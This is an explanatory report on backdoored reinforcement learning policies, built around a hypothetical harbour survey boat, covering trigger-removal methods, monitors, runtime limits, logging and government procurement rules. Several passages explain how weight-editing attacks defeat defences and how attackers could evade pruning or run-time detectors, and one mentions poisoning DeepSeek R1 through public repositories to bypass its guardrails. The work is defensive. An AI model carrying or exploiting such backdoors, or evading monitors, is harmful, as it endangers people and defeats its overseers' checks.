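The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to keep training the policy in clean conditions. Liu and colleagues tried this on a policy that had learned its backdoor from a hostile practice opponent in the game Surround. After 128,000 more steps against normal players, the trigger still worked 69.5% of the time, down from 83.2%. Nearly all of the drop came in the first 102,400 steps, so more of the same training might not have helped much. With triggers in 30% of steps, the policy's return rose only from 0.7 to 3.1, compared with 9.4 without triggers.

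This is not surprising, since clean training does little to change a policy's response to a trigger that never appears in it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *BIRD* that fine-tuning was even less effective against TrojDRL. The table shows average returns for two of their Atari games.

| Treatment | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Qbert, no trigger | Qbert, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
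| None | 298 | 8 | 13,488 | 150 |
| Fine-tuning in clean conditions | 317 | 11 | 13,151 | 173 |
| Filtering observations (subspace projection) | 142 | 140 | 4,941 | 6,180 |
| BIRD | 320 | 269 | 13,389 | 12,694 |

Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the return with the trigger present from 33 to 309 in Breakout, but only from 2.1 to 3.0 in Pong. Fine-tuning sometimes helps, but the agency can't rely on it.

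### Finding the trigger and unlearning it

BIRD tries to reconstruct the trigger, then trains the policy to ignore it. It needs a clean environment and the model's value network, the part that estimates future reward. The method has four steps:

1. Search for a small change to the observations that leads the policy to actions the value network rates highly. If an attacker rewarded the policy for obeying a trigger, the value network will have learned to expect a high reward when the trigger is present.
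2. Add this change to ordinary episodes and measure the real reward. If the reward falls by at least 90% of the largest possible difference, treat the change as a trigger.
3. Find the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, and reset their weights to zero.
4. Retrain the policy on the real reward, with the reconstructed trigger in some episodes, while keeping its behaviour in ordinary episodes close to the original.

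The third step matters because the reconstruction is rarely exact. In a cooperative combat game with the real trigger present, policies that went through all four steps won 90.7% of rounds, compared with 6.7% for policies that skipped the reset.

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) starts from recorded failures instead. It picks out the time steps that contributed most to each failure, then looks for the few input values that account for the policy's actions at those steps. It treats the average of those values as the trigger and retrains the policy to act sensibly when the trigger appears.

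To protect normal performance, they prove that

$$|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\hat\pi)| \le C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected return in clean conditions, $\pi$ is the original policy, $\hat\pi$ is the retrained one and $C$ is a constant. KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in situation $s$. If retraining keeps that difference small in ordinary situations, normal performance can't change much. The formula can't be used to confirm that the backdoor has gone.

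SHINE requires runs in which the trigger appeared, though it does not require a clean environment. Before the boat enters service, the agency will have such runs only if its staged tests happened to include the trigger. After an accident, the agency could get them from the boat's logs.

Guo and colleagues added an unlearning step to *PolicyCleanse*, the trigger search described earlier, to remove backdoors that another player's moves activate. The unlearning step beat other cleaning methods by at least 3% in winning rate. Such backdoors are the closest published case to a policy that reacts to two launches.

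### Why BIRD and SHINE fail on edited policies

Vyas and colleagues applied both methods to policies attacked by TrojDRL, which plants its backdoor during training, and by InfrectroRL, which edits a finished policy's weights. These are the average returns after cleaning:

| Game | SHINE, after TrojDRL | SHINE, after InfrectroRL | BIRD, after TrojDRL | BIRD, after InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
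| Pong | 20.9 | −20.4 | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 330 | 5 | 275 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 545 | 190 | 548 | 264 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the first cleaned policy won almost every point and the second lost almost every point.

Vyas and colleagues explain the failures only by saying that existing defences concentrate on finding triggers in the observations. The methods suggest a fuller explanation. BIRD's search for a trigger relies on a value network trained on the attacker's rewards. InfrectroRL never changes a reward, so a high value does not help identify its trigger. BIRD therefore probably reconstructs the wrong trigger and resets the wrong neurons.

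Retraining is also unlikely to remove the backdoor. InfrectroRL alters neurons so that they output zero unless the observation closely matches the trigger. Training changes weights in proportion to their effect on the result, so it leaves a neuron's weights unchanged while that neuron outputs zero. If the reconstructed trigger is only roughly right, the altered neurons still output zero and keep the attacker's weights. This may have happened with SHINE, which averages input values over several time steps and could easily miss the exact pattern.

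If this explanation is correct, the harbour agency has an easy countermeasure: record the activity of all 128 hidden neurons in its policy during the 10,000 ordinary test voyages and delete any that never switch on. Deleting them can't change the policy's behaviour in those voyages, but it might remove a neuron that matters in a rare emergency, so the agency would have to repeat its staged tests. An attacker who expected this check could evade it by making the hijacked neuron respond slightly to ordinary traffic. Vyas and colleagues did not test such pruning, and Chen and colleagues mention it only as future work.

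Even against attacks during training, how well the methods work depends on the type of attack. Yu and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance each method restored. Against ordinary attacks, BIRD restored 88% and SHINE restored all of it. Against an attack that kept its rewards within normal limits, BIRD restored 64% and SHINE restored 72%. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the drop is plausible because such attacks leave weaker traces in the rewards.

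### Filtering the observations

Another approach leaves the policy alone and removes the trigger from what it observes. Bharti and colleagues proposed this in 2022, with a mathematical guarantee. The defender collects clean observations and calculates the directions in which they vary most, written $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in order. The first $d$ directions form the "safe subspace" $E$. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) gives the filter as

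$$\mathrm{Proj}_E = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^\top$$

This keeps the part of an observation that lies along the safe directions and deletes the rest.

Suppose the boat has two speed sensors that always agree, so a clean pair of readings might be (4, 4). A trigger that adds 3 to the first reading and subtracts 3 from the second changes the pair to (7, 1). The filter replaces both readings with their average, which gives (4, 4) again and removes the trigger.

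The core of the guarantee is that, if an ordinary observation $s$ lies in the safe subspace and the trigger $f$ lies entirely outside it, then

$$\mathrm{Proj}_E(s + f) = \mathrm{Proj}_E\, s + \mathrm{Proj}_E\, f = s + 0 = s$$

The policy receives exactly what it would have received without the trigger, so it acts the same way and earns the same return.

In practice the defender has to estimate the subspace from samples, which introduces an error $\varepsilon$. The proof therefore needs two more assumptions, which *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) states when it applies the method to programs that control mobile phone networks. The first is that the policy's output changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input, and the second is that the average size of a triggered observation is at most $B$. The error then shifts the policy's output by at most $L \varepsilon B$ on average at each step, and more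 clean samples reduce $\varepsilon$. In that study the filter restored full performance with as few as eight clean observations.

The filter works only if the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. If the attacker adds 3 to both speed readings, the result is (7, 7), which the filter leaves unchanged. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis showed this problem in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. In Breakout, their trigger was a missing tile in the wall, which looks like part of the game. The filter removed a white square in the corner of the screen but not the missing tile, and the policy's return did not recover. Two launches beside the survey boat would probably pass through the filter too, since the radar detects launches every day.

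The filter also harms normal play, cutting the clean return by more than half in both games in the first table above. It is slow on screen images. Yu and colleagues needed 1.3 hours to run 1,000 episodes with it, compared with 14 minutes without. It would be fast enough for a boat policy with 20 inputs, but it deletes the directions in which readings rarely vary, and the policy may need some of those in an emergency.

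### Watching the network while it runs

A trigger that looks ordinary in the observations may still cause unusual activity inside the network. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis used this idea to build a detector for a lava-crossing task in which the trigger was a cross of lava squares. They recorded neuron activations over 10,000 clean episodes and set a normal range for each neuron, leaving out the highest and lowest 2% of values. The detector flagged episodes with too many activations outside these ranges. At its best setting, it caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without.

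The detector needs no knowledge of the trigger and very little computing. But the result comes from one small task, and the researchers found the best setting by comparing many settings on episodes with a known trigger. An agency that doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison. It can only choose a false-alarm rate, without knowing the detection rate.

If the harbour boat makes 200 voyages a year, a 3% false alarm rate would produce six false alarms. That would be acceptable if each one only switched the boat to the autopilot. If the policy finishes surveys 10% faster than the autopilot, six switches a year would lengthen the average voyage by only about 0.3%. But a voyage lasts much longer than a walk across a small grid, so the real number of false alarms could be higher.

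A detector that counts unusual neurons might also miss InfrectroRL, which uses only one neuron per layer. A second rule could catch it by raising an alarm whenever a neuron switches on after staying off in every test voyage.

Later run-time detectors, such as *PolicyGuard* and Yu and colleagues' BehaviorGuard, watch the policy's behaviour instead. BehaviorGuard also intervenes. For each step it calculates

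$$D = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2}{2}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible actions and $z_k$ measures how unusual the probability of action $k$ is: its distance from its average in clean runs, divided by its normal spread. Suppose a policy normally turns to port with probability 0.1, give or take 0.05. A sudden rise to 0.9 is 16 spreads from normal and adds 128 to the score.

BehaviorGuard waits until five steps in a row exceed its alarm level, because about 5% of ordinary steps do so. It then replaces about half of the policy's actions with reference actions. On four Atari games, this restored nearly all of the lost performance or more, and running the policy took 18% longer.

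The method would need changes for a boat because its reference action is whatever the policy typically did at that point in a clean run, regardless of the current situation. That may work in Breakout, but a rudder command from an earlier voyage could steer the boat into a pier. Yu and colleagues also leave for future work how to recalibrate when conditions change and how to handle attackers who train a policy to avoid detection.

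### Limits outside the policy

A separate program between the policy and the rudder can block dangerous commands without having to detect a backdoor. It works the same way whether the backdoor came from the maker, an edited file, a practice opponent or a simulator. Guo and colleagues' *PNAct* experiments showed that training a policy to respect safety limits is no substitute for such a program.

For the harbour boat, this program could cap the speed, limit how quickly the rudder moves, keep the boat inside a charted area and enforce a minimum distance from other vessels. The distance must allow for the time the boat takes to stop:

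$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + u\left(t + \frac{v}{a}\right) + e$$

Here $v$ is the boat's speed, $t$ the delay before it starts to slow, $a$ its deceleration, $u$ the speed of an approaching vessel and $e$ the sensor error. Suppose the boat travels at 3 metres a second, reacts in 1 second and slows by 0.3 metres a second every second. If the other vessel approaches at 5 metres a second and the sensors are accurate to 5 metres, the minimum distance is 78 metres. Halving the boat's speed reduces it to about 40 metres.

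How much the limits disrupt the boat's work depends on the traffic. In a quiet channel the program might intervene once a week, but near a ferry terminal it could stop the boat every few minutes. The agency can measure the disruption by repeating its 10,000 test voyages with the limits switched on.

Cutting the throttle is not always safe, because a stationary boat in a shipping channel is an obstacle. When the program intervenes, it should hand control to a simple fallback controller, here the conventional autopilot, which steers to open water. The autopilot should keep control until a person switches the policy back on, because otherwise an attacker could make the boat alternate between the two. The autopilot must also work without anything from the suspect model, including the model's software for interpreting the radar.

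### What an attacker could still do

The limits would stop the boat from ramming a launch, but an attacker who knows the trigger would have other options:

- **Blocking traffic.** The policy could cross 90 metres ahead of a large ship, which is outside the limit but too close for the ship to stop. The distance rule should therefore allow for the other vessel's size and course.
- **Spoiling the survey.** The policy could drift a few metres off its line over a shoal, leaving the depth there unmeasured. The recorded positions would show the gap, as long as somebody checks the coverage before publishing the chart.
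- **Wasting time.** Two launches could trigger the policy every day, so that the autopilot had to take over each time. They could do much the same to a clean policy by coming within 78 metres.
- **Deceiving the limits.** False radio positions could hide a vessel from the program or invent one. It should compare the radio with the radar and act on whichever shows the nearer vessel.

Action limits are less useful when the harm comes from inaction, because doing nothing breaks no limit. The backdoored network-defence agent in CAGE-2, for example, did not respond to an intruder when the trigger appeared. An agency that uses a network-defence agent should keep its conventional intrusion alarms running and let them trigger a response when the agent does not.

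### Network access, logs and withdrawal

The computer that runs the boat's policy only has to receive sensor readings and send two numbers, for the rudder and the throttle, so it needs no internet connection. Removing the connection would stop hostile code in a model file from contacting its owner, and would stop a language model from sending out passwords. It would not prevent a bad rudder command. The main drawback is that staff have to install updates in person. A network-defence agent can't work in isolation, but the agency can restrict its account, for example by letting it disconnect a computer but not change the firewall.

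Without logs, the agency may never find a backdoor's trigger, though logs don't stop the backdoor itself. The boat should record every observation, the policy's command, the command that the boat carried out and the hash of the policy in use. With 20 inputs and two numbers for each command, that is 24 numbers twice a second, or about 0.7 megabytes an hour. This is small enough for the agency to keep logs of whole voyages, and it should, because a policy with memory can react long after the trigger has gone. The log should be on a separate device, where the policy's computer can add entries but not erase them.

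The agency also needs a quick way to withdraw the policy. A crew member should have a physical switch that gives control to the autopilot, and the office should be able to send the same command by radio. The radio command should only turn the policy off, because if it could also load a new one, an intruder could use it to install a backdoor. The office then removes the policy's hash from the approved list so no boat will start with it again.

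Reverting to the previous version of the policy is risky because both versions may have the same backdoor, especially if it came from a shared base model, simulator or library. The autopilot is safer until the agency knows where the backdoor came from. Crews should practise switching to the autopilot on ordinary survey days, partly to check whether it still works after months of little use.

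## Government rules and contract terms for acquired models

Most of the precautions described so far are voluntary, but some would be compulsory if the harbour agency were part of the US federal government. Which precautions were compulsory would depend mainly on whether the agency bought the policy or downloaded it for free, and on whether the boat counted as a national security system.

### Rules for US civilian agencies

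*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out the main US rules on buying AI. The memorandum, by the head of OMB (the White House budget office), covers contracts that agencies have put out to tender since 30 September 2025. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research.

An agency must test a proposed system as far as practicable before choosing it. The contract must let the agency keep testing the system with its own data, which the supplier should not be able to see. The supplier must provide the access and time for these tests. An official must also authorise the system before the agency starts using it.

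Other protections in the memorandum are optional. It encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one performs badly, and suggests that they consider asking for notice before a supplier adds new components.

The testing rules refer to datasets, which suits a language model better than a control policy. The harbour agency needs a simulator to test its boat, but a supplier could meet the data requirement without providing one.

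A companion memorandum adds duties for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect human life, critical infrastructure or public safety. A reinforcement learning policy that steers a boat among ships probably qualifies. According to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*, the agency would then need to test the system before use, assess its impact, provide adequate human oversight and stop using the system if it did not comply.

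If the agency downloads the policy for free, it has no contract in which to include the required terms. The agency still needs official authorisation and must still meet the duties for high-impact uses, but nobody outside the agency has to help with the tests. Free downloads therefore come with the fewest duties, even though their makers are often the hardest to identify.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies that buy a language model to request documents such as a model card, which usually summarises the training and known risks. Agencies may also ask about training done abroad and changes made by a reseller. A similar exception covers models under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should still check them before use. The rules address bias and accuracy, not sabotage, and do not apply when an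 agency buys a control policy.

Federal agencies must also follow general security standards from NIST. One control in its catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, blocks the installation of unsigned components. Each agency decides which components the control covers, so an agency could apply it to model files without waiting for a new rule.

### Defence and national security rules

The defence authorisation act for 2026 became law in December 2025 and gave the Defense Department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must address model tampering, supply chain attacks and model serialization attacks, which hide hostile code in a model file.

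Under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the department must also write a security framework and make its contractors follow it. The section covers a system's weights, source code, training data and development methods, and the software used to evaluate it. This is broad enough to include the reward code and probably the simulator. But the department must weigh the framework's security benefits against how much it would slow AI development, and the section sets no deadline for the new contract rules. The rules will bind only companies that have an agreement with the department, so they won't apply to a stranger who uploads a policy to a model hub.

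A separate team must assess the department's major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). Lawfare warns that the department may pay less attention to safety in these assessments than the law's wording suggests.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, a presidential memorandum from June 2026, also requires military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement in effect covers backdoors, because anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can degrade the system whenever they like. But the memorandum does not explain how an agency could show that a model has no backdoor.

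The requirement may have been written with a different problem in mind. Fudan University cites a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that links it to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and to suppliers that interrupt or change their own services. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

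Vought's two memoranda, the presidential memorandum and sections 1512 and 1513 do not mention reinforcement learning or require signed models, so an agency could comply with all of them and still install an unsigned model.

Congress may add more rules through the 2027 defence act, which it was still working on in October 2026. That month, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's version with a Senate committee's. An earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

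Another proposal, a Senate amendment in the Congressional Record (2025), would have required defence contractors to certify the sources of their AI data. That certification would reveal little about a policy trained in a simulator.

### Joint guidance and the British approach

Voluntary guidance from security agencies addresses the harbour agency's problem more directly than the binding rules do. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US agencies NSA and CISA and their partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand recommend using signatures and checksums to confirm where model files came from and that nobody has changed them. They also advise organisations to inspect downloaded pretrained models in a separate, secure area before using them.

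Britain also relies on voluntary measures for model security. Under its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should publish hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can verify them. This provision is more specific than OMB's memoranda. Britain's compulsory standard for recording algorithms, mentioned earlier, requires departments to tell the public which tools they use, but a department could complete its entry without checking the model's weights.

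### Excluding models by country of origin

Governments can also restrict models based on who made them. Under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, the Defense Department must remove AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek or its backer, the investment firm High Flyer, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department. The law allows exceptions for purposes such as research and testing.

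The department must consider, but need not adopt, a wider ban on companies from certain countries. For civilian agencies, Vought's stated policy is to prefer American AI when buying, where the law allows, but it does not ban foreign AI.

The best argument for exclusion is that the available checks are weak. If an agency can't reliably find a backdoor, it has to consider who might have wanted to plant one and who could have forced the maker to help. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a CSET policy brief, describes a long record of Chinese and Russian attacks on software before it reached users. A ban is also quick to apply and costs little, and an agency has a better chance of suing or prosecuting a maker in its own country.

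The best argument against relying on exclusion is that the maker's nationality does not show who altered the model. One of Lohn's main examples is the American company Juniper Networks. Attackers whom investigators linked to China changed the code in its security products, and nobody noticed for several years. A ban on Chinese products would not have helped Juniper's customers.

Outsiders can also tamper with Chinese models without the maker's involvement. The policy institute IAPS reports in *AI Integrity* that a security researcher backdoored DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. IAPS counts this as a real-world attack, but one person carried it out, so it is weak evidence of organised sabotage.

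It can also be hard to tell where a policy comes from. Tidemark Lab might be American but have started with a Chinese checkpoint and trained it in a Canadian simulator against ships that an anonymous user uploaded. A rule about the lab's nationality would not cover the checkpoint, the simulator or the ships.

Most of the disagreement is about how well the checks work against a capable attacker. Suppose one policy in 100 from a distrusted source has a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 from a trusted source. The detector from the earlier example catches 95% of backdoored policies and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, so about one in 1,900 of the distrusted source's policies that pass would have a backdoor. A policy from that source that passed the check would be safer than an unchecked one from the trusted source. But if a government could run the same detector before releasing its policy,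 the source would matter far more than a clean result.

A maker's origin is a good reason for the harbour agency to do more checks on a policy, and sometimes to reject it, but a policy from a domestic maker still needs to be checked.

The 2026 US debate about open-weight models has mostly concerned a different danger, what people might do with very capable models. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). By July, restrictions on American models were increasing companies' interest in open alternatives, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026).

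The White House's plans then appeared to change within about a week. On 5 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the White House's voluntary review of advanced models would leave out open ones. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026) then reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. A small policy for controlling a boat would fall outside the review either way.

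These events support arguments both for and against downloading models. An agency running a downloaded model on its own computers would have kept working in June, when users of Anthropic's service could not. But Khawam points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A developer who discovers a backdoor can't recall the copies that agencies have already installed.

### Proposals for shared checking

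Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for a single organisation to fully vet all the outside data and models it uses. They propose a certification body or a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Either could do some of the vetting for many agencies.

Lohn proposes that the defence and intelligence agencies list the models, datasets and software libraries that their critical systems use most. A trusted repository would then hold versions known to be good and a security score for each. NIST would develop the guidelines. Even without a repository, the list could include a hash for each item so agencies could check their own copies. The hashes should not use MD5, an old method that lets an attacker create a good file and a malicious one with the same hash.

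A repository would make it harder to download the wrong file by accident, as has happened in government. In 2016, a student uploaded software packages whose names resembled those of popular ones. Lohn reports that the uploads reached 23 US government accounts and two military accounts.

Agencies could save a lot of money by sharing checks. If 20 harbour agencies want the same policy and a thorough check costs $100,000, separate checks would cost $2 million in total. A central body could spend $300,000 on a better check and still save $1.7 million.

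A mistake in the central check would affect all 20 agencies. If the check detects backdoors 70% of the time, a backdoored policy has a 30% chance of being approved for everyone. Suppose two of the agencies also run different tests of their own, each with a 50% chance of detecting the backdoor, and share the results. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss the backdoor is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The total cost would be $500,000, a quarter of the cost of separate checks. The benefit would be smaller if the tests tended to miss the same backdoors.

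The repository would also be an attractive target, since anyone who could replace an approved file would reach every agency that used it. Publishing the hashes through a separate system would help agencies detect a replaced file.

Delay is another problem. If a check takes four months and the maker releases a new version every three, the approved version will always be out of date. Agencies might have to choose between a policy with a known navigation fault and a corrected one that nobody has checked. A central body could reduce the delay by checking only what changed in small updates.

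The White House has ordered national security agencies to set up something similar to a repository. The agencies had 120 days, until early October 2026, to start shared exchanges of data and models and to submit standard testing methods for review. But the order for the exchanges does not mention security scores or checks on the models. Without those, an exchange could spread a backdoored model faster.

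IAPS makes four recommendations, mainly for the most advanced AI systems:

- government-led exercises in which teams attack AI infrastructure and try to poison models
- voluntary security frameworks from NIST
- a centre where AI developers and national security agencies share information about threats
- new government research programmes on finding sabotaged models, protecting AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems in use

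The information centre would probably help the harbour agency most, as long as it also served agencies that use small reinforcement learning policies. If one harbour found that two launches could make its boat swerve, other harbours could switch to their autopilots the same day. The current proposal is for developers of advanced AI and national security agencies, so a harbour might never receive the warning.

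Like Reese and colleagues, IAPS recommends several layers of defence. Because nobody can be certain a model is clean, one layer is meant to block harmful behaviour while the model runs. The speed and distance limits on the boat serve this purpose at little cost, and the agency can introduce them without waiting for a new institution.

### Contract terms for the harbour boat

An anonymous uploader signs no contract, so the agency must pay a supplier for the model to get enforceable promises. The supplier might still start from Tidemark Lab's download, but it would be responsible for what it delivered. The table lists terms the agency could ask for and whether Vought's purchasing memorandum requires them.

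| Subject | What the supplier agrees to do | Status in the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Signed files | Sign every checkpoint, and send the expected hash and signer's identity separately | No rule |
| Training records | Provide the starting weights, reward code, settings, random seeds and intermediate checkpoints, and name every pretrained model used, including practice ships | General advice on documentation |
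| Simulator and code | Provide the simulator's source code and the exact version of every library, with permission to rerun the training | Duty to address rights to code and models, with no mention of simulators |
| Testing | Deliver the weights in a weights-only format, and allow 60 days for tests that the supplier has not seen | Duty to provide access and time |
| Changes | Give 30 days' notice of any new version, and never update the boat remotely | Advice to consider notice of new features |
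| Backdoors | Pay for the investigation, a replacement policy and other agreed losses | No rule |

The list of pretrained models matters because a contractor may not consider a practice ship part of the product. The memorandum tells agencies to decide whether suppliers should disclose their own use of AI, and this is a good case for requiring disclosure.

Some suppliers will refuse to hand over a simulator that they also sell to others. The agency could instead inspect it at the supplier's office, then run all its own tests in a different simulator. It should still require the weights, because the boat has to run without a network connection. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding language model weights where practicable, but that advice does not apply here.

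The same memorandum tells agencies to state that certain requirements are material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a breach. The harbour agency could do this for the signature, the training records and the notice of changes. Urgent repairs may need less than 30 days' notice, but the boat should use its autopilot until the agency has tested the new version.

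The contract should define a backdoor by how the model behaves. If the agency had to prove that someone planted the backdoor, it would probably never recover any money, because sabotage can look like bad training. The definition could cover any behavior that a particular input repeatably triggers, that breaks the agreed safety limits, and that the supplier did not disclose. The supplier would then pay whether or not it knew about the problem.

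The agency also needs a fair way to decide who caused a backdoor. It should keep a sealed copy of the delivered checkpoint and test the trigger on it. If the trigger works, the supplier pays. If it works only after the agency's own fine-tuning, the agency pays, unless the supplier provided the simulator or another component that caused the backdoor. Harmless training can strengthen a weak backdoor, so in disputed cases an independent tester should repeat the fine-tuning on the sealed copy with clean components.

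Suppose the contract costs $150,000 and the agency discovers a backdoor a year after delivery. With the simple simulator, training a replacement from scratch costs $137,500, and four person-months of investigation cost another $60,000. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to the contract price, the agency has to pay the remaining $47,500. Holding back 20% of the price for two years would secure only $30,000 of what the supplier owes.

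A collision could cost far more than a small supplier can pay. The agency should therefore require liability insurance and check whether it excludes cyberattacks or deliberate sabotage. Injured parties could probably still claim against the agency, whatever the supplier had promised. Suppliers will charge for taking on these risks, and the agency should include that charge when it compares buying a model with training its own.
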